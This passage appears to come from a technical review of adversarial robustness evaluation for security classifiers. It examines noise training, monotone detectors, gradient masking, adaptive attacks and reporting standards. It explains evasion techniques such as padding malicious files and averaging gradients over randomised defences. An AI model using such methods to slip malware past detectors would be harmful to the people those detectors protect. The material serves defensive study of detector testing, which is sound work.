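| Boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER, without features that known attacks lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Making the classifier monotone did not help on the EMBER features, which attackers can lower as well as raise. Most of the reduction in evasions came from choosing better features. Adding monotonicity to the 40 chosen features removed the last 1 per cent of evasions but lowered AUC by 16 points.

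The monotone trees' score of 100 per cent follows from the proof, as long as the attacker cannot lower the features. The random forest also scored 100 per cent, but it has no such proof. Its features were selected using examples from the same kinds of attack it was then tested on, and a new attack might succeed.

Herzog and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of accuracy, citing an earlier monotone detector whose detection rate fell by about 13 per cent. They observed that linear detectors and ordinary neural networks start by adding up the contributions of an app's features, so harmless features can cancel suspicious ones. For example, one suspicious feature with a weight of 2 and five harmless ones with weights of −0.5 each add up to −0.5, but their maximum is still 2.

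Their detector, MalSets, uses maxima. A language model turns each string in the app into a list of numbers, which a small network processes. For each position in the list, MalSets keeps only the largest value found among the app's strings. If S is the app's set of strings and o the set that an attacker adds, the value kept at position j is

r_j(S ∪ o) = max(r_j(S), r_j(o)) ≥ r_j(S)

The last layer combines these values using only non-negative weights, so adding strings never lowers the score. The network before the maximum can also use negative weights, so MalSets is less constrained in what it can learn than a detector that is monotone throughout.

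In tests covering 30 months of apps from Google Play, none of five attacks evaded MalSets, even when they added up to 100 code fragments per app. Given the proof, a successful attack would have indicated a bug in the software. The more informative result is that MalSets matched the best existing detectors on unaltered apps, according to Herzog and colleagues. They acknowledge that attackers could also remove or disguise code, which the guarantee does not cover. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might instead start from a harmless app with a low score and add only a little malicious code.

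### What a feature-space test can still establish

Tests on real objects are slow. Pierazzi and colleagues needed about a month to run all their configurations, while the search by Allagan and colleagues took a median of 0.3 seconds per site. Those who defend feature-space tests can also cite a theorem from Pierazzi and colleagues that a realisable evasion exists only if an evasion also exists in feature space, under limits that allow every change the attacker could really make. A defender who rules out every feature-space evasion within those limits therefore rules out every realisable one.

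This argument requires limits that are wide enough and a search that cannot miss an evasion, and accuracy on Gaussian noise meets neither requirement. A small norm budget is too narrow because transplanted code can change dozens of features completely. The exhaustive search on phishing sites meets the second requirement up to its maximum budget, but a failed PGD attack does not, since a better attack might have succeeded.

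A feature-space evasion proves that a real one exists only if the attacker can set the features involved to any values without side effects. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a 2026 paper on cybersecurity classifiers, defends unrestricted changes to phishing features by arguing that the attacker builds the page. That is reasonable for links and forms, but less so for the age of the domain. For network traffic, *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) restricts the attack to features that the sender controls. Even so, the altered records could contain fractions of a packet or byte counts that contradict the packet sizes, and the test did not show whether the altered traffic would still carry out the attack.

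## What accuracy and false-negative rates on an adversarial test set show

Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 200 are malicious. It misses 10 of the malicious inputs and raises 98 false alarms. An attacker then alters the malicious inputs, and the detector misses 120 of them. The harmless inputs haven't changed, so it still raises 98 false alarms.

| | Before the attack | Under attack |
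|---|---|---|
| Malicious inputs caught | 190 | 80 |
| Malicious inputs missed | 10 | 120 |
| Harmless inputs let through | 9,702 | 9,702 |
| False alarms | 98 | 98 |
| Accuracy | 98.92% | 97.82% |
| False-negative rate | 5% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |

Twelve times as many malicious inputs now get through, yet accuracy has fallen by only 1.1 points. The reason is the small share of malicious inputs, π:

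accuracy = 1 − π × (false-negative rate) − (1 − π) × (false-positive rate)

With π = 0.02, a 55-point rise in the false-negative rate lowers accuracy by 0.02 × 55 = 1.1 points. A program that labelled everything harmless would be 98 per cent accurate, slightly better than the detector under attack.

If half of the test inputs were malicious, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 97 per cent before the attack and 69.5 per cent under it. Accuracy figures from two test sets are therefore hard to compare unless both have the same share of malicious inputs.

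### Holding false alarms constant

The false-negative rate doesn't depend on this share, but a detector can easily lower it by flagging more inputs of both classes. A detector that labels every input malicious has a false-negative rate of zero under any attack. Noise training can accidentally have a milder form of this effect, because it may shift the scores of both classes while the threshold stays fixed.

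Suppose that the scores of harmless and malicious inputs in the example follow normal distributions of equal width, and that the attack lowers every malicious score by the same amount. If the operator lowers the threshold until the detector flags 5 per cent of harmless inputs, the false-negative rate under attack drops from 60 to about 33 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, it drops to about 21 per cent. But the detector is no harder to fool than before, and the number of false alarms rises from 98 to 490 or 980. A noise-trained detector with a false-negative rate of 33 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent would therefore be no better than the original detector with a lower threshold.

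To compare detectors fairly, the tester sets a separate threshold for each one, using unaltered harmless inputs held back from both training and testing, so that every detector flags the same chosen share of them, such as 1 per cent. The tester then keeps the thresholds fixed and counts the altered malicious inputs that each detector misses. Setting a threshold for a very low false-positive rate requires many harmless inputs. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 harmless inputs produce only one false alarm on average, which is too few to set the threshold reliably.

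The tester can also plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends such a curve for defences that can refuse to classify an input, to show how much the refusals reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

### Testing with random noise

Even at a fixed false-positive rate, the result depends on how the tester altered the malicious inputs. The simplest method is to add random noise, but this repeats the conditions a noise-trained model was trained under. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) describes models trained on CIFAR-10 images, some with Gaussian noise, and tested on images with noise of the same strength. Adding noise to as little as 5 per cent of the training images substantially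 improved accuracy on the noisy test images. This is good evidence that the training helps with noisy images, such as those from a poor camera, but not that it helps against an attacker.

Random tests rarely find rare errors. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. A linear detector that makes no errors on 10,000 noisy copies of a malicious input at σ = 0.1 could still have a true error rate of about 3 in 10,000, and the nearest error would then be only 0.34 from the original input.

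Basuki and Kurniasih tested their intrusion detectors by adding noise with σ between 0.01 and 0.10 to harmless connections that a detector had labelled correctly, then counting how many became false alarms. This test didn't measure missed attacks. A random forest trained without augmentation had a false-alarm rate of 0 per cent at every noise level, but on the study's adversarial samples its F1 score fell by 100 per cent in all three classes of attack, meaning it identified none of them correctly.

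These results are compatible because the noise test measured only whether noise causes false alarms, whereas an evasion attack causes missed detections. The test used only harmless traffic, so a program that labelled everything harmless would also have scored 0 per cent.

The noise test did reveal a side effect of augmenting only one class. One version of Basuki and Kurniasih's neural network was trained on noisy copies of infiltration traffic (σ = 0.05) but not of harmless traffic. When they added noise of the same strength to harmless connections, this version raised false alarms on 9.28 per cent of them, compared with 2.19 per cent for the version trained on artificially generated infiltration samples. They attribute this to the first version having learned to associate the noise itself with infiltration. Adding noise to every class should prevent this, because the noise would then no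 longer help predict the label.

### Examples made without the defended model

The random forest's complete failure should also be interpreted with some caution. The adversarial samples came from a generative model trained separately on each class of attack. Training favoured records that a second network could not easily distinguish from real ones, and the random forest played no part in training either network. For infiltration, which had too few real examples, the generator failed the researchers' own quality measure, so a detector that did not classify its output as infiltration may have been correct.

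Nearly all the detectors trained on samples from this generator did better on the adversarial samples than on real traffic. One network's F1 score for infiltration more than quadrupled. Basuki and Kurniasih suspect that this network had memorised the generator's patterns, and they recommend that future tests use an independent generator or a standard attack. The version trained on noisy copies of infiltration samples failed on every generated infiltration sample, but this is weak evidence against noise training, given the quality of the generated samples.

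A more common shortcut is to attack an undefended model and reuse the altered inputs on the defended one, as Zantedeschi and colleagues did with their ResNet images. This can make a defence look better than it is. In the two-counter example, noise training replaced a weight of 1 on the first script counter with a weight of 0.5 on each. An attack computed on the old detector changes only the first count, and for a file with a score of 1, lowering that count by 1 reaches the boundary. On the new detector, the same attack has to lower it by 2, so noise training appears to double the change an attacker needs.

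An attacker who knows the new weights instead lowers both counts, which takes a change only 1.41 times as long as before. With an L2 budget of 1.5, the transferred attack would always fail on this file and the direct attack would always succeed.

A good score against transferred examples shows that the old perturbations no longer work. Training a second model with different random settings can have some of the same effect. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum" and write that such tests have very limited value.

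Transferred examples are more useful for checking a direct attack, which computes its examples on the defended model itself. If transferred examples evade that model more often, something is wrong with the direct attack. For this check, Carlini and colleagues suggest using a source model as similar as possible to the defended one, trained on the same data, and choosing examples that the source model misclassifies with high confidence.

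### Attacks on the defended model and gradient masking

In a direct attack, the tester computes the perturbation from the noise-trained weights. A good score could then mean that the model makes few errors within the perturbation budget, or that the attack missed errors that exist. A common reason for missing them is gradient masking, where the model's gradients are absent or misleading but the errors remain.

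Multiplying the PDF detector's weights and constant by 1,000 doesn't move the decision boundary, so every file gets the same label as before. But the malicious file's score is now 600 and its loss is about e⁻⁶⁰⁰, so small that the gradient rounds to zero in single precision. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the file unchanged. The detector would appear perfectly robust in the test, even though the attacker's blank pages and unused fonts work as well as before. An attack that lowered the score directly, instead of raising the loss, would reveal the problem immediately.

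*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes three causes of masking. Gradients can vanish or explode, as in this example. Operations with sudden jumps, such as rounding, can shatter them. They can also be stochastic, changing from one query to the next because the model uses random numbers. The paper examines nine uncertified defences presented as white-box secure at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and finds that seven relied on masked gradients.

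Noise training alone adds no rounding or randomness at prediction time, so it can mask gradients in fewer ways than many other defences. A neural network's predicted probabilities can still get so close to 0 or 1 that its gradients vanish, whether or not it was trained with noise.

Testers commonly look for five signs of masking, which Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, list as follows:

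- A single-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative one such as PGD.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack without a budget fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Most of these signs would be impossible if the attacks worked properly. For example, an attacker allowed a larger change can always make a smaller one, and an attacker with no limit can copy the feature vector of a harmless file. The incomplete FGSM search by Zantedeschi and colleagues shows the third sign even on an undefended network, so a weak attack can produce these signs without any masking.

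Another simple check is to double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the shorter run stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on common image datasets usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though attacks on some models have needed a million.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

To design an adaptive attack, the tester works out why the defence might stop existing attacks and changes the attack to get around it. Against a noise-trained neural network, this may require little more than extra steps, several random starting points and a loss that does not vanish. Against noise-trained decision trees, the tester can fit a surrogate model to those trees or use an attack that needs only the output labels. If the detector uses binary features, the attack should flip them.

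A good score against a careful adaptive attack is the strongest experimental evidence that a defence works, but it isn't proof. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

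Adaptation matters especially when a detector adds noise at prediction time. A gradient computed from one noisy copy may point in a useless direction, so the attacker averages over many:

average gradient = (1/T) Σₜ ∇ₓ loss(x + ξₜ, y)

Here T is the number of random draws and ξₜ is the noise in draw t. This technique, called expectation over transformation, finds a direction that works for most draws. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers who propose randomised defences now have to include checks for masked gradients. Attackers have also averaged over Gaussian noise to get past shattered gradients in models that use no randomness.

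Popovic and colleagues showed how much averaging the gradients can change a result. They tested a defence that combines adversarial training with Gaussian noise added to the network's weights at each prediction, using images from 100 ImageNet classes. Under PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255, the network without noise classified 50.94 per cent of images correctly, and the network with noise 60.60 per cent. When PGD averaged its gradients over 25 draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50 per cent. The noise made the network easier to fool than the one without it, even though the defence had shown none of the five signs of masking.

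The same problem affects *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, the image study from December 2025 that adds noise to test inputs. The researchers trained a network on PGD examples and noisy copies, computed attacks on it, and then added noise with σ = 0.1 to the attacked images before classifying them. The paper calls these attacks white-box, but they were computed without accounting for the added noise, and it describes no attack that averages over that noise. The added noise typically has an L2 length of 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, while an FGSM perturbation within the study's budget has a length of at most 1.7.

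Accuracy under FGSM rose from 47.05 to 65.41 per cent, which the researchers attribute to adding noisy copies to the training set. But they also added noise at test time and changed the learning-rate schedule. With the original schedule and noise in both training and testing, accuracy was 55.95 per cent, so about half of the 18-point gain came with the change of schedule. The other half cannot be credited to noise training, because the attack was not adapted to the noise at test time.

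Other results in the paper also suggest that the attacks were not working properly. One version of the network, trained on data divided among ten participants, had an accuracy of 66.23 per cent on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 51.51 per cent under FGSM but rose to 77 per cent under PGD with the same budget, and an effective attack would not make a network more accurate. The tests may have used different images, which could explain some of this, but then the figures would not be comparable.

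### Random noise as a control

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, but it is a useful control. Testing the model on random noise under the same size limit as the attack shows how often random changes alter its answer. Comparing that rate with the attack's success rate shows how much the attack gains from choosing the direction of its changes.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, used such a control on two intrusion datasets, CIC-IDS2017 (75 features) and N-BaIoT (114 features). They tested XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and two neural networks, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. Both networks were already trained on many other tables, and they classify new rows using a set of labelled examples, without further training. They gave each model 2,000 labelled rows and 1,000 test rows to classify, and repeated every experiment five times.

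For each model, they trained a small neural network to imitate its output probabilities, ran 50 steps of PGD on this surrogate, and submitted the altered rows to the original model. The L∞ budget, ε, ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations of each feature. The noise control changed each feature by a random amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

The evasion rate is the share of initially correct classifications that changed under attack or noise. The gap in the table is the rate under attack minus the rate under noise, on a scale from 0 to 1.

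| Dataset | Model | Budget ε | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.20 | 0.380 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 0.30 | 0.385 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL | 0.05 | 0.351 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| N-BaIoT | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.30 | 0.543 |
| N-BaIoT | XGBoost | 0.10 | 0.520 |
| N-BaIoT | XGBoost | 0.50 | 0.386 |
| N-BaIoT | TabICL | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| N-BaIoT | TabICL | 0.50 | 0.514 |

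The largest gaps were 0.385 on CIC-IDS2017 and 0.543 on N-BaIoT, so choosing the direction often made a large difference. With ε = 0.5 on N-BaIoT, the attack changed XGBoost's prediction on 64.7 per cent of rows, while random noise changed it on 26.1 per cent. Without the random-noise control, a reader might attribute the whole 64.7 per cent to the attack's choice of direction.

The clearest warning comes from TabICL on CIC-IDS2017, where the attack often succeeded at ε = 0.5, but noise succeeded almost as often, with a gap of 0.006. Nassiri and colleagues interpret this as general sensitivity to perturbation. TabICL's gap on N-BaIoT at ε = 0.05 was just as close to zero. A gap near zero can mean that noise and the attack both succeed often or that both rarely do, so a report should include both rates.

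This matters particularly for noise training, which none of the three models had received. Suppose noise training reduced XGBoost's error rate under noise from 26 to 5 per cent but its evasion rate only from 65 to 60 per cent. The gap between the two rates would grow from 39 to 55 points, even though the model had become slightly harder to evade.

Despite its name, the control is also not equal in size to the attack, because noise spread evenly between −ε and ε has only about 58 per cent of the L2 length of an attack that changes every feature by the full ε. Random changes of exactly +ε or −ε would be a closer match. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying at least 10,000 random draws per input, because an attacker who can query the model freely needs only one that works.

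The main limitation is that Nassiri and colleagues treated every feature as changeable and did not require the altered features to be consistent with one another. They describe the results as vulnerability in the model's feature space, not proof that an attacker could send such traffic. Their evasion rate also includes harmless connections that the model came to label as attacks, so it is not a false-negative rate. However, they computed the perturbations on surrogates, and attacks computed directly on the original models might succeed more often. The surrogates agreed with the originals on 98 to 99 per cent of unaltered rows, but they may still respond differently to small changes.

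### A short reporting standard

Averages over several attacks, such as those Chen and colleagues reported for *SAGE*, can understate how many inputs are vulnerable. If two attacks each succeed on a different 30 per cent of malicious files, the average success rate is 30 per cent, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60 per cent. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an input as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it.

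They also give a long checklist for evaluating defences, but warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item. For a noise-trained detector, a report should include at least the following:

- The four error counts on unaltered and altered inputs, for the noise-trained detector and for the same detector without noise training.
- The false-negative rate of each detector, with thresholds set in advance to give the same false-positive rate on unaltered harmless inputs.
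- The features that the attack could change, their number and scale, and the norm and budget.
- The model on which the tester computed the attack, the number of steps and random starts, and the effect of doubling the steps.
- The false-negative rate at a range of budgets, up to one at which every malicious input gets through.
- The false-negative rate under random noise with the same budget and the same changeable features.
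- The share of malicious inputs that the detector caught under every attack.
- For any detector that adds noise at prediction time, the result of an attack that averages over that noise.

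## How much noise training gains against attacks aimed at the trained model

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran their own attack directly on a noise-trained network, which Zantedeschi and colleagues had not done. Carlini and Wagner could not obtain the defence's original code, so they rebuilt it from the published description, keeping the same noise levels and drawing fresh noise for each training image.

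For each of the first 1,000 test images, they picked a wrong label t at random and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. The search minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max_(i≠t) Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0 )

where Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The second term reaches zero once no other class scores higher than t. Using raw scores avoids the vanishing gradients that extreme probabilities cause.

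The attack succeeded on every image, with or without the defence, as an attack without a budget should. The average L2 length of the changes is more informative:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded activation only | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Noise training only | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Noise training alone increased the size of the attacker's average perturbation by 30 per cent on MNIST and 18 per cent on CIFAR-10. Zantedeschi and colleagues had measured more than a doubling against FGSM on MNIST. The two tests used different networks and averages, but much of the earlier gain probably arose because FGSM is a weak attack.

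The successful changes were also only about a third as long as the typical training noise on MNIST and a quarter as long on CIFAR-10.

### Whether the attacks become visible

Zantedeschi and colleagues argued that noise training makes attacks easier to spot. Carlini and Wagner found the adversarial images no easier to spot than those made to attack an undefended network. They showed example images but described no test with human viewers.

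The distances support them, at least on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.56 typically shifts each colour value by 2.6 brightness levels out of 255. With noise training, the shift is 3.0 levels. FGSM produced more conspicuous images because it moves every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that hardly affect the answer.

Visibility matters little for a malware detector, but the extra distance might matter. In the PDF example, a 30 per cent gain with unchanged weights would raise the malicious file's score from 0.6 to 0.78. The attacker's padding lowers the score by 0.7, so the detector would catch the padded file. The attacker could then raise the page count by 0.4 instead of 0.3 and evade the detector again. The defender could get the same gain by lowering the threshold by 0.18, but this would cause more false alarms. Carlini and Wagner did not report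 the ordinary accuracy of their networks, so any accuracy they lost in gaining the extra distance is unknown.

They also tested MagNet and APE-GAN, two defences that use additional networks to clean up altered images. Although the three defences work in different ways, each increased the size of the change needed to fool the network by roughly 30 per cent. Without a defence, the average change needed on CIFAR-10 was 0.30, 0.43 and 0.56 in the three tests, presumably because the networks differed. This spread is larger than the 0.10 that noise training gained on CIFAR-10.

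### Noise training beside adversarial training

Ford and colleagues measured tolerance to noise and distance to the nearest error in three CIFAR-10 networks: one with ordinary training, one with noise training and one with adversarial training.

On average, noise training and adversarial training both increased tolerance to noise and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training improved tolerance more, while adversarial training improved distance more. The PGD search stopped at a distance of 1, so the averages may understate the advantage of adversarial training. Ford and colleagues concluded that training on Gaussian noise "moderately improves adversarial robustness".

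The networks' resistance to noise was incomplete. Accuracy on noisy test images was 77.5 per cent at σ = 0.15, and it fell as the noise increased, from 94.8 per cent with training and testing at σ = 0.025 to 62.2 per cent at σ = 0.25. Training accuracy stayed above 99 per cent throughout, so the networks had largely learned the noisy training set without learning to handle noise on new images.

They also tested the networks on images altered in ways unrelated to random noise. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. For the noise-trained networks, they drew a different σ for each image, up to the limit shown.

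| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise, σ up to 0.1 | Noise, σ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest fog | 94.9 | 86.8 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| Heaviest fog | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Greatest loss of contrast | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| Average over all alterations | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 74.7 |

Noise training with σ up to 0.1 improved the overall average but cut accuracy on low-contrast images from 85.7 to 19.4 per cent. The network had probably learned to ignore small differences between pixels, which are the only differences in a low-contrast image. Adversarial training had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

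Even the protection against Gaussian noise depended on the exact form of the noise. On ImageNet, noise training with σ up to 0.4 raised average accuracy on noisy images from 40.3 to 67.5 per cent. On a published version of the same test, which stored the noisy images as compressed JPEG files, accuracy rose only from 36.6 to 40.3 per cent. The compression removed most of the gain, although people could hardly see the change it made to the noise.

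Ford and colleagues suggested testing on noisy images as a quick check of other defences, because several defences that only masked their gradients did no better on these images than an undefended network. This check can't show whether a noise-trained model resists attacks, since such a model should do well on noise either way.

These image results are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks are old and the 2025 comparison of 229 image models by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence on how the two kinds of robustness are related. The 2017 test is still a useful measured example of how much a noise-trained network can gain against a competent direct attack.

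### Radio signals and structured noise

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) shows how strongly the gain depends on σ. The network under attack recognises a signal's modulation, the way it encodes data in a radio wave. The attacker transmits a second signal, which adds a perturbation to the first at the receiver.

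The researchers made ten noisy copies of each training signal. Networks trained at σ = 0.001 and σ = 0.005 were more accurate than the original network at every attack strength tested, while networks trained on much stronger noise were less accurate. Less noise worked better against weak perturbations and more noise against strong ones, so the best σ depended on the attacker's perturbation budget. At σ = 0.001, making more copies increased robustness but lengthened training.

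Part of this gain may come simply from training on more data. Kim and colleagues noted that additional data improved the network anyway because it had more parameters than training examples. When describing the defence, they did not state whether they recomputed the perturbations for each retrained network. If they reused the old ones, the figures show resistance only to a transferred attack.

In June 2026, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, compared plain Gaussian augmentation with noise shaped to match the effects of an attack. Their main experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They produced the structured noise as follows:

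1. Train an ordinary network and choose one of its inner layers.
2. Record the layer's signals for clean images and for attacked versions of the same images.
3. Calculate how the differences vary and which of them tend to occur together.
4. Add random noise with this pattern to the layer, freeze the network up to that point, and retrain the later layers on clean images.

The pattern of the noise greatly affected accuracy, even with the same average variance. Under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the network without noise classified no images correctly at an L∞ budget of 0.16. Accuracy rose to 4 per cent with noise spread equally and independently over the layer's signals, to 8 per cent when the noise strength varied from signal to signal, and to 33 per cent when the noise also included the correlations between signals.

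Those comparisons concern noise inside the network. Plain Gaussian noise on the input, with σ = 0.45, did about as well as the structured noise against weak and moderate attacks but worse against strong ones. Combining input noise of σ = 0.25 with structured noise worked better than either alone, especially against strong attacks. Adversarial training did better still. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, its accuracy was 74 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for structured noise.

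Preble and colleagues also found a useful pattern without using an attack, by calculating it from the layer's response to images with plain Gaussian noise. Under AutoPGD with a budget of 0.18, this pattern gave an accuracy of 33 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the pattern calculated from AutoPGD. With a budget of 0.04, it was slightly worse, at 69 per cent compared with 72. The noise is equal in every direction at the input, but the network's weights give it a distinct shape by the time it has passed through a trained layer or two.

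These results do not isolate the effect of noise training, because the Gaussian noise stayed on during the tests. Preble and colleagues also did not say which network supplied the gradients or whether the attacks averaged over the noise. With noise added inside the network, PGD did more damage than a single-step attack, and the white-box attacks did more damage than a black-box one, as expected if the gradients are sound. But the noisy network that Popovic and colleagues defeated by averaging gradients had also passed those checks.

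### Choosing σ and paying for it

The useful values of σ in these experiments range from 0.001 for radio signals to 0.45 for pictures of clothing. A value that works on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to what will work on another, even when both have features scaled from 0 to 1.

The distance between classes gives a rough upper limit on the noise level σ. If a malicious example and a typical nearby harmless one are D apart, with a flat boundary halfway between them, then by the half-space formula 1 per cent of the noisy copies cross the boundary when σ = D/4.65. For D = 1, this is about 0.2. With much more noise, a growing share of the copies would carry misleading labels. The closest pair in a dataset is a poor basis for this calculation because one of the two examples may be mislabelled.

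The loss of accuracy varies just as widely. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the network that Ford and colleagues trained without noise was 75.9 per cent accurate. Training on noise lowered this to 75.5 per cent at σ = 0.1, 74.2 per cent at σ = 0.4 and 72.4 per cent at σ = 0.8. The loss at σ = 0.4 was much larger on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 images with the mildest fog, noise training lowered accuracy by 3 points with σ up to 0.1 and by 16 points with σ up to 0.4. Accuracy on these images is a fair guide to accuracy on clean ones, because the fog barely affected the network trained without noise.

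The difference is probably due to resolution. ImageNet pictures have many more pixels, and a network can average neighbouring ones to remove most of the noise. A phishing detector with 30 features has far less repetition to average over, so it may lose a lot of accuracy at a σ that is harmless on large photographs.

A defender can choose σ with a small experiment:

1. Scale the features and pick several candidate values, including zero.
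2. Train a few models at each value with different random settings, because the differences between values may be no larger than those between runs.
3. Set each model's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on unaltered harmless inputs.
4. Measure the false-negative rate on unaltered malicious inputs and on inputs attacked using that model's own weights, at several budgets.
5. Choose σ from these results, then confirm the choice on data that played no part in it.

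Accuracy on noisy copies should not decide the matter.

The choice also depends on how many attackers adapt. Suppose training with noise at σ = 0.1 lowers the false-negative rate under attack from 60 to 50 per cent but raises it on unaltered malware from 5 to 8 per cent. If a is the share of malicious inputs that attackers have altered, noise training reduces the total number missed only when 10a is greater than 3(1 − a), that is, when a is above about 23 per cent.

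Ford and colleagues drew σ at random for each example, so the model trained on some nearly clean copies as well as very noisy ones. This avoids committing to a single noise level but still requires choosing an upper limit, and their results with limits of 0.1 and 0.4 differed considerably.

### The missing measurement on security data

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the false-negative rate of a noise-trained security detector under an adaptive attack. Companies may have run such tests privately, and journal articles that never appeared as preprints may report others. The wider field of adversarial examples for tabular data is also comparatively little studied, according to *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026).

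In Chen and colleagues' tests on X-IIoTID, noise training raised macro F1 under PGD from 10.80 to 77.77 per cent, but every defence was tested on the same precomputed inputs rather than on attacks recomputed for each trained model. Macro F1 also falls when a detector raises false alarms or mistakes one type of attack for another, so it cannot be converted into a false-negative rate. Their nine attacks may be only eight, because the scores for PGD and the basic iterative method, another repeated form of FGSM, agree to two decimal places for every defence on all four datasets.

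Basuki and Kurniasih used noise to augment the infiltration class, which had only seven real test examples, so even its ordinary error rate is uncertain. The generator that produced their adversarial samples did not use the detector's weights.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* describes training on noisy, partly blanked copies of malicious files but unaltered harmless files. The detector could therefore have learned to treat the disturbance itself as a sign of malware, just as one of Basuki and Kurniasih's networks seems to have learned to associate noise with infiltration. Because the detector disturbs every file in the same way before it votes, a high detection rate on rewritten malware is convincing only alongside the false-positive rate for harmless files under the same vote.

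AURORA, an open-source program from Silva and colleagues, can run the missing test. It has five attacks, four of which need only a model's outputs and therefore work on decision trees. It can also round counts to whole numbers and keep categories valid. Some of its scores need careful reading because they give less weight to evasions that lie beyond a plausible distance T from the original. A successful change of length T counts as 1, and one of length 1.3T counts as 0.73. If noise training forced every attack to go 30 per cent further, the adjusted success rate could fall from 100 to 73 per cent even though every malicious input still got through. The unadjusted false-negative rate would show this, because it would stay at 100 per cent.

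The closest measurement so far is a 2023 test by Wang and colleagues. Retraining a traffic detector on noisy copies roughly halved PGD's success rate but did not stop an attack that generated its changes with a neural network.

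## Whether training on simulated perturbations protects against realistic attacks

Wang and colleagues retrained their traffic detector on feature vectors with added noise and tested it on altered feature vectors, whereas a real attacker has to alter the traffic itself. Other researchers have trained detectors on altered vectors and then tested them on altered objects, such as malicious programs that still run after the changes. Most of them also trained a version of each detector on altered objects, to see how much protection is lost by training on vectors, which take less work to alter.

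Nearly all of these experiments used optimised perturbations in training, so they test whether simulated attacks can replace real ones in training. They provide only indirect evidence about Gaussian noise, and that evidence is stronger for some kinds of data than for others.

### Text, botnet traffic and Windows malware

The main reason to train on simulated attacks is that they are faster to generate. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) found that PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter a malware vector. AIMED, which rewrites a Windows program and runs it in an isolated machine to check that it still works, took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, generating the 1,500 examples used for retraining takes three seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED.

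They compared realistic and unrealistic training examples on three tasks, each with its own standard of realism. In text classification, a realistic change had to preserve meaning and grammar, stay close to the original wording and not look suspicious. Replacing words with synonyms met this standard, but misspelling them did not. A proofreading program removed 87.4 per cent of the successful examples with misspellings, but only 7.3 per cent of the successful examples with synonyms.

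The second task was to detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. A realistic change had to keep the features consistent, so that sending more packets also meant sending more bytes. The FENCE attack is designed to follow such rules, but none of the vectors PGD produced followed them.

For Windows malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues counted only AIMED's working programs as realistic. They compared these programs with vectors from PGD and from MoEvA2, a search method that can follow rules about the file format. Every vector MoEvA2 produced under these rules satisfied them, but that does not guarantee that a matching program exists.

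The table shows the percentage of realistically altered inputs that each model classified correctly. For text, the test attack is a second synonym method that none of the models had trained on. The unrealistic examples are misspellings for text and PGD vectors for the other tasks.

| Test data | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
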